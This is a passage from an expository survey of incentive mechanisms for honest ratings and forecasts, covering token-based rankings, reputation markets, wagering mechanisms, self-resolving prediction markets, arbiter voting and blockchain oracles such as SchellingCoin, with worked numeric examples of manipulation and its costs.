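Sales are a noisy measure of quality, since most people who look at a good lamp don't buy it, but the noise averages out over many sales. As long as the noise is unrelated to the raters, it makes their income less predictable without giving them a reason to lie. Raters also gain less by colluding, because if twenty of them agree to praise a bad lamp, they earn nothing until somebody buys it.

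### Tokens on a ranking

Rajat Bhattacharjee and Ashish Goel developed this idea between 2006 and 2009, most fully in *Algorithms and Incentives for Robust Ranking* (2007). Raters place positive or negative tokens on items, and an item's score is the number of positive tokens minus the number of negative ones. Whenever the item brings in money, the site divides part of it among the token holders. Early tokens receive more, and a parameter $s$ sets how much more. When $s=2$, the $n$-th token receives

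$$\frac1{n(n+1)}=\frac1n-\frac1{n+1}$$

of the shared revenue.

| Token | Share of the revenue | Total for all tokens so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2nd | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 3rd | 1/12 | 3/4 |
| 10th | 1/110 | 10/11 |

The shares always add up to less than 1, so the site can't run out of money however many tokens people place. Later tokens also don't change a holder's share. The first person to back a lamp gets half of its shared revenue no matter how many people follow her. In RewardRating, she would earn nothing unless others bought coins after her.

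*Reputation Markets* (Yan and Van Roy, 2008) describes the main idea as making any inaccurate ranking an opportunity for profit. For example, suppose 6% of the people who see lamp A buy it and 3% of those who see lamp B do, but A has a score of 40 and B has 80. The shop divides 12,000 views a month between the lamps in proportion to their scores, and shares $1 per sale among the raters. Each lamp then sells 240 a month.

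A rater who notices the mistake can place a positive token on A and a negative one on B. Hers is the 41st token on A, so it earns about 14 cents a month. The negative token cancels the 80th token on B, and under the same formula she has to pay that token's share, about 4 cents. She makes 10 cents a month, and other raters can make similar trades until the scores have changed enough:

| Score of A | Score of B | Next token on A earns | Next token against B costs |
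|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | 14 cents | 4 cents |
| 60 | 60 | 10 cents | 5 cents |
| 80 | 40 | 7 cents | 7 cents |
| 90 | 30 | 6 cents | 10 cents |

The trade stops being profitable when A's score is twice B's, matching the ratio of their quality. An item of quality $q$ and score $n$ has sales proportional to $qn$, and its next token receives about $1/n^2$ of the revenue, so the token earns an amount proportional to $q/n$. This amount is the same for both lamps only if their scores are proportional to their quality. If the shop instead gave both lamps equal views, the scores would settle in proportion to the square root of quality. A would still rank above B, but its score would be only 1.4 times B's.

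If the maker of lamp B adds tokens to it, he makes it cheaper for others to bet against it. Splitting his tokens among several accounts gains him nothing, because the formula uses only the number of tokens. Extra accounts would help him if the shop gave free tokens to every new account. The shop has to limit free tokens anyway, because a positive token can earn money but never lose it. It also needs a deposit from anyone who places a negative token, because the holder could otherwise abandon the account instead of paying what he owes.

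Favoring early tokens rewards people for looking at new items, but it also rewards them for being fast. A program that places the first token on every new lamp would collect half of all the shared revenue without judging a single lamp. Charging for tokens would help if the price exceeded what the first token on an average lamp earns.

### A market that includes a manipulator

The lamp example assumes that raters know which lamp is better. Yan and Van Roy ask what happens when finding out costs money and someone is trying to distort the result. In their model, people trade a contract instead of tokens. The contract pays whatever an item earns per view in the future, and the item's reputation is the estimate of its quality that an outsider can make from the contract's price.

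The market has three kinds of traders:

- Informed users pay a cost $c$ to observe the item's quality, apart from some noise that nobody can observe.
- Uninformed users pay nothing and learn what they can from the price.
- A manipulator also observes the quality, but he has an outside interest in the item's reputation. He may be its maker or a competitor, and the users don't know which, or how much he cares.

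Yan and Van Roy assume that all the uncertain quantities follow normal distributions and that users dislike risk to the same degree, $a$. In equilibrium, users must be indifferent between paying for information and doing without it. The typical error of the reputation, divided by the typical error of someone who has paid for information, is then

$$e^{ac}.$$

Suppose users dislike risk enough to pay about 5 cents to avoid a coin toss for a dollar ($a = 0.1$). The reputation's error is then about 11% larger than an informed user's if investigating an item costs $1, and 35% larger if it costs $3. Users who mind risk less make larger trades on what they know, which brings the price closer to the truth.

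Users' uncertainty about the manipulator's motives does not affect how accurate the price is. When users are less sure whether a high price means high quality or a determined owner, information becomes more valuable and more of them pay for it. Their trades correct the price until information is again worth exactly what it costs. This works only if some users are still uninformed and can decide to pay.

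In Yan and Van Roy's formula, the price is half the difference between the observed quality and its average, plus a multiple of the manipulator's interest in the reputation. This can't be quite right, because the multiple is negative when the price is a good guide to quality, so an owner who wanted a better reputation would push the price down. Their solution appears to leave the informed users' trades out of the manipulator's calculation. With those trades included, the weight on quality is between a half and one, and the multiple is positive. The result about $e^{ac}$ doesn't depend on this formula.

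They also find that the manipulator loses money on his trades, on average, if the price explains more than half of the variation in observable quality. A simpler argument suggests that he always does. One trader's gain on a contract is another's loss, and users can stay out of the market, so they trade only when they expect to gain, and the losses must fall on the manipulator. He may still profit overall if a better reputation is worth more to him outside the market than he loses on his trades.

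Extra accounts don't help him, because buying a hundred contracts from one account moves the price exactly as much as buying one contract from each of a hundred accounts.

The market needs the manipulator, because without him the price would reveal everything the informed users knew. Uninformed users would get the same information for free, and the informed ones would regret paying for it. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing, and someone would gain by investigating, so neither situation is an equilibrium. The same problem arises if users know the manipulator's motives exactly, because they can then allow for his trades. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described this paradox for financial markets in 1980.

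As with the no-trade theorem, someone has to pay for the research, and here the manipulator does. Fans who buy contracts on a favorite band could also pay for it, and so could a site that shares its revenue, as Bhattacharjee and Goel propose.

### Bets that need no subsidy

If raters are willing to risk their own money, a center can pay for honesty without adding any, provided that it will eventually see an outcome. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, have each person choose a wager $m_i$ and then report a forecast $r_i$. After the outcome $\omega$, the center returns

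$$m_i\left(1+s(r_i,\omega)-\frac{\sum_j m_j\,s(r_j,\omega)}{\sum_j m_j}\right),$$

where $s$ is a strictly proper scoring rule with values between 0 and 1. A person therefore makes money if she scores better than the group's average, weighted by the size of the wagers.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol bet on whether a new lamp will sell a thousand units this year, and the center uses the quadratic score, 1 minus the squared error.

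| | Wager | Forecast | Gain if it does | Gain if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $10 | 80% | +$1.13 | −$2.38 |
| Bob | $10 | 50% | −$0.98 | +$1.53 |
| Carol | $20 | 60% | −$0.15 | +$0.85 |

Each column sums to zero, apart from rounding. Ann's own score makes up a quarter of the group average, so she keeps three quarters of any improvement in her score. She does best to report her true belief, whatever Bob and Carol report. In peer prediction, she could count on honesty being her best choice only if the others were honest too.

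If Carol splits her $20 among four accounts that all report 60%, nobody's payment changes. She also can't gain by having them report different things. Lambert and colleagues show that a group maximizes its total expected payment only when every member is honest, and this also applies to one person with several accounts. Jurca and Faltings's payments, by contrast, worked only if the center knew how many accounts that person had.

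These results assume that people choose their wagers before their forecasts, care only about their average winnings, and don't change their beliefs when they see that others want to bet against them. Fully rational people with a common prior would change their beliefs, so the no-trade theorem would again keep them from betting. Lambert and colleagues reply that real people do bet in such markets, for reasons much like those Tirole listed. A later version of the paper, *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (2014), proves that a mechanism of this kind is essentially the only one with a short list of desirable properties, including resistance to fake accounts.

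However, the winners aren't always the people who know the most. Chen, Devanur and colleagues point out in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that when people disagree, somebody can bet on a probability between theirs and profit whatever happens. In the example, Dan could wager $10 on 62% without knowing anything about lamps. He would gain 6 cents if the lamp sold a thousand units and 14 cents if it didn't.

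### Paying in influence instead of money

Many sites would rather not handle their raters' money. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe a method that rewards raters with influence instead of money. A recommender system, such as one that suggests films, uses other people's ratings to predict what a user will like. When she later rates a film herself, the system can use her rating to check whether each earlier rating made its prediction better or worse.

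Their algorithm, the influence limiter, keeps a running total of these effects for each rater. A rater's next rating can do no more harm than the total good his earlier ratings have done, plus a small starting allowance of $c/n$. A rater who has done no good can therefore do at most $c/n$ of harm in total, and an attacker with $n$ fake accounts can do at most $c$.

Suppose the site wants 100 fake accounts to add at most 1 to its total squared error, so each new account starts with an allowance of 0.01. The system predicts a 50% chance that a user will like a film, and a new rater's opinion would raise this to 80%. If the user then disliked the film, the squared error would rise from 0.25 to 0.64, far more than the allowance. The limiter therefore lets the rater move the prediction only to about 51%. If the user likes the film, the error falls by almost 0.01, and the rater's allowance nearly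 doubles. If the rater keeps being right about similar films, the allowance grows at almost that rate at first, and the seventh rating counts in full.

Because influence grows so quickly, a good rater would need only about one more correct rating if the site wanted to allow for 200 fake accounts instead of 100. In general, the information that the limiter discards from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to $\log(n/c)$. Resnick and Sami also prove that no method with the same protection can do much better in the worst case, because a good rater at first looks just like someone guessing at random. So no useful system can resist an unlimited number of fake accounts, since it would have to ignore everybody.

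The limiter does not depend on any assumption about how many raters are honest, and a rater who wants as much influence as possible does best to be honest. But it limits a rater's total damage, not the damage to any one item. A restaurant owner could rate other restaurants accurately for months, then use all the influence he had gained to praise his own. The site would still have benefited from his ratings overall, but his customers could be misled. The limiter also counts only the immediate effect of a rating. An attacker might use a rating to mislead the system about later predictions, and Resnick and Sami leave that problem open.

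*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* extends this kind of guarantee to people deciding whether to deal with one another. It limits the damage each malicious user can do, and the guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible tastes.

### Buying the evidence

In Yan and Van Roy's model, a manipulator can change the contract's price but not the revenue that determines its payout. But a seller can change both by buying his own product.

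Suppose lamps A and B both have a score of 60, but A sells 360 a month and B sells 180. B costs $30, and its maker pays the shop a commission of $3 on each sale, of which the shop shares $1 with token holders. When the maker buys his own lamp, he gets back everything except the commission. If he also holds the first three tokens, he recovers another 75 cents, so each fake purchase costs him $2.25. To make B look as good as A, he needs 180 fake purchases a month, which cost him about $405. He has to keep buying every month, because once the fake sales stop, raters can profit by betting against B again.

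That is far more than the 10 cents it cost to attack RewardRating, but it may still be cheap advertising. Token holders earn money on every sale, real or fake, so an honest rater who notices the fake sales and expects them to continue earns more by backing B than by exposing it. In a reputation market, the attacker could also buy contracts on B before faking the revenue, then profit from them.

Faking demand costs even less when customers don't pay for each use. *Music Streaming Fraudster Gets 18 Months in Prison* (Cowen, 2026) describes how Michael Smith created thousands of fake accounts on music streaming services between 2017 and 2024 and used them to play songs he owned, most of them generated by AI. He had as many as 10,000 accounts running at a time and collected more than $8 million in royalties, according to *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026). *North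 Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) names musicians and the streaming services among the victims. If token holders had been paid according to the number of plays, they would have had a financial incentive to recommend his songs.

### Selling because it is on top

Revenue can mislead raters even when every customer is real. Suppose the shop ranks the two lamps strictly by score, and the top one gets 10,000 of the 12,000 views. If B is wrongly ranked first, it sells 300 a month and A sells only 120. At scores of 46 for A and 74 for B, a token on A earns 5.3 cents and a token against B loses 5.4 cents, so a rater who places both to correct the ranking loses money overall.

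Someone willing to make 15 such trades at once would put A on top and earn about $2.90 a month, so a large trader who knows the lamps can correct the ranking even when a small one can't. The shop can also avoid the problem by dividing views in proportion to the scores, as in the earlier example, or by paying token holders according to revenue per view. But revenue per view is still misleading if people are more likely to buy a lamp because it is on top.

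Fake customers can exploit the same effect. *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues, 2020) studies a shop that uses clicks to learn which products people like. It cites a report that some Amazon sellers paid $10,000 a month to firms that promised to get them into the top positions. In the paper's simplest example, customers look only at the first of two products. If fake customers arrive early and make the worse product look better, the shop puts it first. Customers then never see the better product, so the shop never learns that they prefer it.

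Golrezaei and colleagues prove that with standard learning methods, the clicks lost in this way can grow in proportion to the number of customers, even if the number of fake customers grows only as fast as the square of the logarithm of the total. For a million customers, that square is about 190, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. They propose two remedies. One is for a shop that knows roughly how many fake customers to expect, which can wait for stronger evidence before deciding that one product is better than another.

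If it doesn't know, it can run about twenty copies of the learning method for a million customers. It assigns each customer to one copy at random, with each copy getting about half as many as the one before. The tenth copy gets only about one customer in a thousand, so if 500 customers are fake, it will probably get one or none of them. This copy learns slowly but reliably, and once its data strongly indicate that one product is better than another, the busier copies use that conclusion too. The slower copy can also use some of their data to learn faster.

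With this method, the number of lost clicks grows at most in proportion to the number of fake customers multiplied by the logarithm of the total number of customers. A few hundred fake clicks can no longer make a wrong ranking permanent, but a seller who can afford to keep buying them can still do damage. The method also doesn't pay raters. A shop could use it to decide which lamps to show and reward token holders from the sales, but fake purchases would still count toward those rewards.

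## Prediction markets that settle on their own last forecast

No future event will settle whether a restaurant is good, or whether an untried policy would have worked. Ordinary prediction markets can't handle such questions because they pay traders according to what happens. A self-resolving market pays them according to what later traders report. Each trader is a rater who reports a probability instead of a number of stars.

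### Paying for improvements to a forecast

When the outcome will become known, a center can use a market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson devised. Traders arrive one at a time, see the current forecast, and may replace it with their own. If the forecast gave the actual outcome a probability of $q_{t-1}$ before trader $t$ arrived and $q_t$ after she changed it, she receives

$$\beta\ln\frac{q_t}{q_{t-1}},$$

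where $\beta$ sets the stakes. She earns money if she improved the forecast and loses money if she made it worse. She can't change the forecast she inherited, so her incentives are the same as under the logarithmic scoring rule, and she does best to state her true belief.

Each trader starts from the previous trader's forecast, so everything in the center's total payment cancels except the terms for the first and final forecasts. For a yes-or-no question that starts at 50%, the center can lose at most $\beta\ln 2$, or $6.93 if $\beta$ is $10, however many people trade.

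### Putting a later forecast in place of the outcome

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, keep this rule but replace the outcome with the forecast of a reference trader who arrives later and has seen more. They revised the paper in 2025. If the reference trader gives each possible answer $i$ the probability $r_i$, trader $t$ receives

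$$\beta\sum_i r_i\ln\frac{q_{t,i}}{q_{t-1,i}}.$$

Her payment is the amount by which she reduced the cross-entropy, a measure of how badly one forecast predicts another. It is also what she would earn on average in an ordinary market if the outcome were drawn at random with the probabilities in the reference forecast.

Take the restaurant from the peer-prediction example, which serves good meals 85% of the time if its quality is high and 45% if it is low. The market asks for the probability that the quality is high. Ann has a good meal, Bob a bad one and Carol a good one, and each takes the earlier forecasts into account. Many more diners follow, and the last of them says 90%. With $\beta$ at $10, the payments are:

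| Trader | Forecast | Pay if an oracle revealed high quality | Pay if an oracle revealed low quality | Pay when the final forecast is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% → 65% | +$2.68 | −$3.68 | +$2.05 |
| Bob | 65% → 34% | −$6.54 | +$6.45 | −$5.24 |
| Carol | 34% → 49% | +$3.72 | −$2.64 | +$3.08 |

Bob was honest and lost money, but when he made his forecast he could expect to gain about $2.04, because he thought that the restaurant was probably poor and that later diners would find this out.

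### Why a trader might mislead the next one

The rule rewards Ann for predicting the final forecast, which can differ from her own belief. The two are the same if she is honest and later diners believe her. Although later diners may move the forecast, on average she expects it to end up where she put it, since she would otherwise have put it somewhere else.

However, a lie also moves the final forecast. Suppose Ann has a good meal and only one more diner will follow. If she reports honestly, she earns 48 cents on average. If she instead reports 21%, the forecast of someone who had a bad meal, she can expect $1.12. Bad meals are rarer and are stronger evidence about the restaurant, so her lie moves the forecast a long way, and one more diner is unlikely to move it back. Srinivasan and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a trader who believes 49% earns far more by reporting 99%,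 because the next trader knows almost nothing and will follow her. Hiding her report from the reference trader doesn't solve the problem, because she would then shift her forecast toward what people believed before she arrived.

Their solution is to put many other traders between her and the reference trader. With two later diners instead of one, honesty is already about a cent better for Ann than claiming a bad meal. In general, if the reference trader has access to $k$ signals that Ann hasn't seen, a lie can separate the final forecast she expects from her own true belief by at most

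$$\frac14\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}-\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)(1-\delta)^k.$$

Here $\eta$ is the probability of the rarest signal, and $1-\delta$ measures how much the signals from good and bad restaurants overlap, where 1 means they are identical. In the example, $\eta$ is 0.15 and the overlap is about 0.906, so each extra diner shrinks the limit by about 9%. The limit is 6.4 percentage points with 31 later diners and less than a hundredth of a point with 100.

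This gives an approximate truthful equilibrium, in which no trader can gain more than a small amount by being the only one to lie. Srinivasan and colleagues also claim a strict one, in which every lie costs money, once $k$ passes a threshold that doesn't depend on the current forecast. For the restaurant, their formula gives 31 diners. But the proof assumes that traders' beliefs stay some distance away from certainty, and they don't. After about 47 diners at a high-quality restaurant, the forecast is typically around 99.99999%. Another 31 diners may then be too few to undo a false report, so a diner again does slightly better by reporting a bad meal after having a good one. She would gain far less than a cent by lying, so the approximate result still holds. But honesty is also worth almost nothing to her, as it was to the eleventh diner in the sequential version of peer prediction.

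### What traders have to know

The argument needs four assumptions about the traders and their signals:

- Traders share a prior, reason perfectly, don't mind risk, and know all this about one another.
- Different signals lead a trader to different forecasts, so later traders can work out what she saw.
- Once the true answer is fixed, one trader's signal says nothing about another's.
- Every trader knows at least a little, and no signal is so rare that it would settle the question by itself.

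The third assumption is the most demanding. If diners judge the kitchen by the décor, a long series of their reports will make the forecast more confident but no more accurate, and the rule will still pay them. Ordinary prediction markets rely on the same assumption to keep traders from bluffing, but their traders lose money on a shared mistake once the outcome is known.

### Stopping at random, and the subsidy

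If traders knew who would be last, she would have no incentive to report honestly, so the trader before her would have none either, and so on back to the first, as in sequential peer prediction. After each report, the center therefore ends the market with a fixed probability $\alpha$. It scores everyone against the last trader, except for the final $k$ traders, who receive a flat fee $R$ because too few people came after them.

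To score about 100 diners with $k$ at 31, the center would set $\alpha$ to 1/131. Each diner then has a 79% chance of being followed by at least 31 others, no matter when she arrives. The drawback is a 21% chance that the market stops within the first 31 reports and everyone gets the flat fee.

With $\beta$ at $10 and a flat fee of $1, the center pays at most $6.93 for the forecasts and $31 in fees. About 100 scored diners share the $6.93, and most of it goes to the early ones. If $\beta$ were $11, the first diner's expected reward would just cover $1 of effort, but no affordable stake would cover it for the hundredth diner, who can add almost nothing to the forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the cost of effort to later work.

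They considered other ways to end the market. A center with $k$ people it trusts could have them trade last. It could also score each trader against whoever comes a fixed number of places later, so that nobody waits long for her money. But if that number is even, traders can alternate between 0% and 100%. Each then appears to correct the previous trader completely and to agree perfectly with her reference trader, so her payment under the formula is infinite. Scoring everyone against the same reference trader prevents this.

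The market still has an uninformative equilibrium, in which everyone says 99% and nobody gains by dissenting. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that these traders earn nothing, since they don't improve on one another's forecasts. But the first trader moves the forecast from 50% to 99% and collects $6.37, nearly as much as 100 honest diners would earn between them. A group whose members haven't eaten a meal could therefore take most of the subsidy and share it.

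### Moving the final forecast

In an ordinary market, traders who know better can profit by betting against someone who pushes the price away from the truth, because the bets settle on the actual outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024), a post on the blog *Bayesian Investor*, argues that this protection disappears when the bets settle on the market's own price. A manipulator can enter as a trader and push the price wherever he likes, and the other traders have no reliable reward for pushing it back. The post's author had made the same objection in 2008 to *Predictocracy*, a book by the legal scholar Michael Abramowicz that proposed such markets.

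The post describes the newer design as an important improvement. Nobody knows which forecast will be the last, so if $M$ of the $N$ traders are manipulators, they have roughly an $M/N$ chance of making it. Manipulation therefore becomes expensive if the market attracts many honest traders.

Manipulating the final forecast costs the last trader nothing, because that trader is paid a flat fee. In the restaurant example, a final forecast of 1% instead of 90% would turn Bob's loss of $5.24 into a gain of $6.32, so he has an incentive to control some of the later accounts. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several reference forecasts to make payments less erratic, which would also weaken this attack. If one of five reference traders forecasts 1% and the rest forecast 90%, the average is 72%.

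A manipulator doesn't have to trade last, either. In the equilibrium, traders believe any earlier report that an honest trader could have made. If the owner of a low-quality restaurant reports 20 good meals from 20 accounts, he multiplies the odds in his favor by about 335,000, and it takes about 30 honest diners to undo this. If enough of them come to bring the forecast back near zero, he loses about $120. The market can therefore punish manipulation, but only if later traders are honest and expect those after them to be honest too. Traders who expect the false forecast to last would expect to lose money by correcting it.

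The post also argues that the assumption of honest traders is more plausible if there is some chance, even a very small one, that the truth will come out and settle the market. It adds that the method should work best where later traders will know more than earlier ones. Its example is a market in spring 2020 on whether a social media site should suppress claims that COVID came from a laboratory. People have since learned more about the question without settling it, so traders in 2020 would have had something real to predict, unlike traders in a market on how many angels fit on the head of a pin.

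### An experiment with urns

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, tested the simpler kind of market, which settles on its closing price. They suspected that traders would answer the question at face value, because the question is the only thing all of them can see and coordinate on. The alternative was that traders would ignore the facts and guess what others would guess, as the economist John Maynard Keynes feared people did in stock markets.

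Six people took part, four of them students. In each of ten rounds, the experimenters randomly put three in an ordinary market and three in a self-resolving one. Both groups estimated the share of black balls in the same virtual urn and saw the same five random draws at one-minute intervals. Each person had 1,000 points to bet per round, and every 100 points won or lost changed their £10 payment by £1. The ordinary market paid according to the urn's true contents, and the self-resolving market according to its own closing price. Markets closed at a random moment between one and two minutes after the last draw. The traders didn't know about this window, so nobody could safely wait to place the final bet.

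Prices were equally volatile in the two kinds of market, and closing prices differed by 13.6 percentage points on average. The average error was 9.6 points in the self-resolving markets and 13.1 in the ordinary ones. That difference came entirely from the ninth round, when the urn was 28% black and the ordinary market closed at 72%. Without that round, the average error was 10.2 points in the self-resolving markets and 9.6 in the ordinary ones.

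Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams claim only that the two kinds of market *can* behave alike, since 20 markets are too few for a statistical test. In interviews afterward, four of the six traders clearly understood how the payments differed. One said it wasn't clear what else they could do but bet on the draws and assume everyone else was doing the same. The instructions may have encouraged this by describing the price as the market's judgment in light of the draws. The experiment also gave traders no reason to manipulate the price, and the researchers suggest that the slightest sign of manipulation might destroy the convention of answering at face value.

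*Self-resolving Information Markets*, a follow-up by Ahlstrom-Vij, supports the original result. Prices in matched pairs of ordinary and self-resolving markets moved together significantly more than prices in randomly paired markets, and the self-resolving markets were practically equal in accuracy to the ordinary ones. The only earlier experiment that Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams knew of is confidential on national security grounds. None of these studies used the design by Srinivasan and colleagues, which has cross-entropy payments and a distant reference trader. Srinivasan and colleagues call testing it the most important next step.

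### Letting arbiters decide, and paying them by peer prediction

A market can also run as usual and have a group of people decide the outcome afterward by looking at the facts. Some live markets settle disputes by a vote of token holders. But the voters may have bet on the result. *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock, 2016) uses peer prediction to make honest votes pay more than votes that favor the voter's own bet.

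In their market, a share pays the fraction of arbiters who vote "yes", much like the asset in Baillon's market for ratings. With 20 arbiters, each can change a share's value by only 5 cents, whereas under a majority vote one arbiter could change the value of every share by a dollar.

The center pairs each arbiter with another at random and pays them only if they agree. The initial rule pays more for agreeing on the less expected answer. If the market closes at a price $\mu$, a matching "yes" earns $S(1-\mu)$ and a matching "no" earns $S\mu$, where $S$ sets the scale.

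Freeman and colleagues found that this can make some honest votes pay barely more than lies. In their example, the question is whether the Democratic candidate leads in the polls. One arbiter in ten reads only sources that always report "yes", one in ten reads only sources that always report "no", and the market closes at 89 cents. An arbiter who checks a neutral source and finds the Democrat ahead expects 90% of the others to vote "yes". That is barely above the closing price, so honesty earns only $0.01S$ more than lying. If the source shows the Republican ahead, honesty earns $0.79S$ more. They therefore replace $\mu$ with the midpoint between what an arbiter expects after a "yes" signal and after a "no" signal, here 90% and 10%. Honesty then earns $0.40S$ more than lying in both cases.

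An arbiter who owns $n$ shares gains $n/m$ dollars by switching one of $m$ votes in their favor. If $u$ is the gap between the two expectations, honesty is the best reply to honest arbiters when

$$S\ge\frac{2n}{mu}.$$

An arbiter with 1,000 shares and one of 20 votes could gain $50 by lying, so $S$ must be at least $125, and the center may have to set aside as much as $2,500 for all the arbiters. Adding arbiters doesn't reduce this total, because each has less influence but there are more of them to pay.

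The money comes from trading fees, which also limit how many shares anyone can buy at very low prices. If no arbiter accounts for more than 0.1% of the money at risk and the facts are perfectly clear, the formula gives a required fee of about 4.6%, even if arbiters can buy all their shares at the lowest possible price. If each person trades only once, a fee of about 5% is enough for much larger stakes or less clear questions.

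The center has to know roughly how much any arbiter has bet, which is hard when traders are anonymous. Freeman and colleagues suggest assigning arbiters only after the market closes, so that nobody can buy shares in a market they know they will judge. They acknowledge that arbiters might still earn more by all giving the same answer. In the polling example, each arbiter would get $0.50S$ by doing this and about $0.45S$ by answering honestly, not counting anything they made on their shares.

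### Settling on evidence

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) addresses the lack of an outcome by asking traders for evidence as well as forecasts. The main example is a market where traders forecast which of several AI models is best at a task. In this market, a piece of evidence is a test question with its answer, and it counts in favor of every model that answers correctly.

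The payment is a market scoring rule whose stakes fall as good evidence accumulates. Trader $t$ receives

$$\beta_t\ln q_t-\beta_{t-1}\ln q_{t-1},$$

where $\beta_t$ is lower than $\beta_{t-1}$ if she has added something useful. Suppose a market on two models stands at 50%, and her questions lower $\beta$ from $10 to $9. If she leaves the forecast alone, she earns 69 cents whichever model wins. Evidence is worth the most when the market is least certain, and the center's maximum loss is no larger than in an ordinary market with the initial stakes.

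Once the market has $K$ questions, it picks a winner by a weighted lottery. If model $i$ answered a share $\theta_i$ of them correctly, its chance of winning is proportional to $e^{\theta_i/\tau}$. The lottery is meant to stop traders from withholding questions that would hurt their bets. A trader who holds 50 of 1,000 questions can shift a two-model result by at most $2.5/\tau$ percentage points. If $\tau$ is 1, this limit is 2.5 points, but a model that gets 80% of the questions right has only a 55% chance of beating one that gets 60% right. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.1 raises that chance to 88% and the limit to 25 points. Hossain and colleagues reply that anyone who wants to know which model is better can ignore the lottery and look at the scores. However, they assume that traders already have their evidence. A trader who has bet on one model and goes looking for new questions has an incentive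 to choose ones that model can answer.

Verifiers also have to reject questions that are wrong, irrelevant or copied. Hossain and colleagues decided against using peer prediction for this because its guarantees usually require that verifiers have no other stake in the result, and here the verifiers may also be traders. A verifier who has already bet wants to admit only evidence that favors the bet. One who plans to trade later wants to reject all evidence, because each accepted piece leaves less money to win.

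The first of these motives can be measured in dollars. With $\tau$ at 0.1 and scores of 80% and 60%, a verifier who owns 1,000 shares in the leading model gains about $1 by admitting one bad question that only this model gets right. Under Freeman and colleagues' approach, the payment for honesty would have to exceed this gain on every question, which could total around $1,000 for this verifier alone. Hossain and colleagues consider such payments generally impractical.

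One proposal is to use an AI model as the judge instead. Traders can challenge its decisions by putting up a deposit, and an auction decides who gets to argue the case. The same model then reviews its decision in light of the written objection. If it reverses the decision, the challenger gets the deposit back with a small reward, and otherwise loses it. Traders no longer vote on evidence they have bet on, but a challenge can succeed only if the model can recognize its own mistake. If the model has a systematic error that written objections don't correct, the market would settle on the wrong answer, and traders who knew about the error could profit by submitting questions that exploit it.

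## Token-holder votes that pay the majority

Some live markets put disputed questions to a vote and pay voters for agreeing with one another, much as the ESP game paid its players. The voters own a particular cryptocurrency token, and each vote counts in proportion to the tokens staked on it. Voters in the majority earn a reward, and the others usually lose part of their stake. The center is a program on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers. Such votes have settled bets worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

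### SchellingCoin

A program on a blockchain can't look up a price or read a newspaper, so somebody has to tell it what happened. Buterin (2014), in *SchellingCoin*, proposed a way to do this without trusting any single source. Vitalik Buterin is a co-founder of Ethereum, and his example was the price of its currency, ether, in dollars:

1. Each participant submits a hash, a scrambled code computed from the price and her account address.
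2. Once all the codes are in, she reveals the price, and the program checks that it produces the same code.
3. The program sorts the prices and takes the middle one as the answer.
4. It rewards everyone whose price falls in the middle half of the list.

The codes are there to stop people copying one another. (In practice each voter also has to mix in a secret random number. Otherwise anyone could try likely prices until one produced her code.)

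The name comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that people can coordinate without talking by choosing whatever stands out. In Buterin's illustration, two prisoners go free if they pick the same number from a list of eight, and most people pick 100,000 because it is the roundest. He argues that the truth stands out in the same way, since suspects in separate rooms can match each other's stories more easily by telling the truth than by guessing the same lie.

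That is plausible for the price of ether, which everyone can look up, but less so for a restaurant's quality, because one diner's bad meal isn't common knowledge.

Buterin also foresaw that voters with a financial stake in the price might misreport it slightly while staying in the middle half of reports. Rounding the price to two digits limits this. Large voters are a bigger problem because anyone with more than half the votes can set the answer, and someone with 49% could announce a false price in advance and frighten the rest into following.

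### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

The simplest version is a vote between a true and a false answer, in which everyone who votes with the majority earns a fixed reward. If the reward is $10, a voter faces these payments:

| Her vote | Most others vote for the truth | Most others vote for the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| True | $10 | $0 |
| False | $0 | $10 |

If everyone else votes for the truth, a lone dissenter loses $10, so honest voting is an equilibrium. Everyone voting for the falsehood is also an equilibrium, for the same reason. A voter does best by choosing the answer she thinks is more likely to win, however sure she is of the facts.

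Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, describes a bribe, conceived by Andrew Miller, that exploits this. The attacker promises $11 to everyone who votes for the falsehood, but only if the truth wins:

| Her vote | Most others vote for the truth | Most others vote for the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| True | $10 | $0 |
| False | $11 | $10 |

Voting for the falsehood now pays each voter more, whatever the others do. If everyone sees this, the falsehood wins and the attacker owes nothing. He has to pay only if fewer than half of the voters take the bribe, so with 1,000 voters he needs at most 499 × $11, or $5,489, to make his promise credible. At 5% annual interest, setting that money aside for a week costs him about $5.

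One of several repairs Buterin considers is to have voters put down deposits and to take more from the minority the closer the vote is. If a voter could lose $1,000, the attacker would have to promise each voter more than $1,010 and be able to pay about $504,000 in total. He would still pay nothing if he won, but far fewer people would have enough money to make the promise.

Another is for the voters to cheat the attacker. If 510 of them vote for the truth and 490 take the bribe, the truth wins and the attacker loses $5,390. But each of the 510 would earn a dollar more by switching, so the plan tends to fail.

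Truthcoin, an earlier design by Paul Sztorc, relies on attackers distrusting one another. According to Kauri's *On Oracles and Schelling Points*, Truthcoin's honest voters earn the most when they win narrowly, so a conspirator gains by promising to join an attack and then voting honestly. This incentive makes secret cartels hard to organize, but it protects less against Miller's bribe, which works even if the voters don't trust one another.

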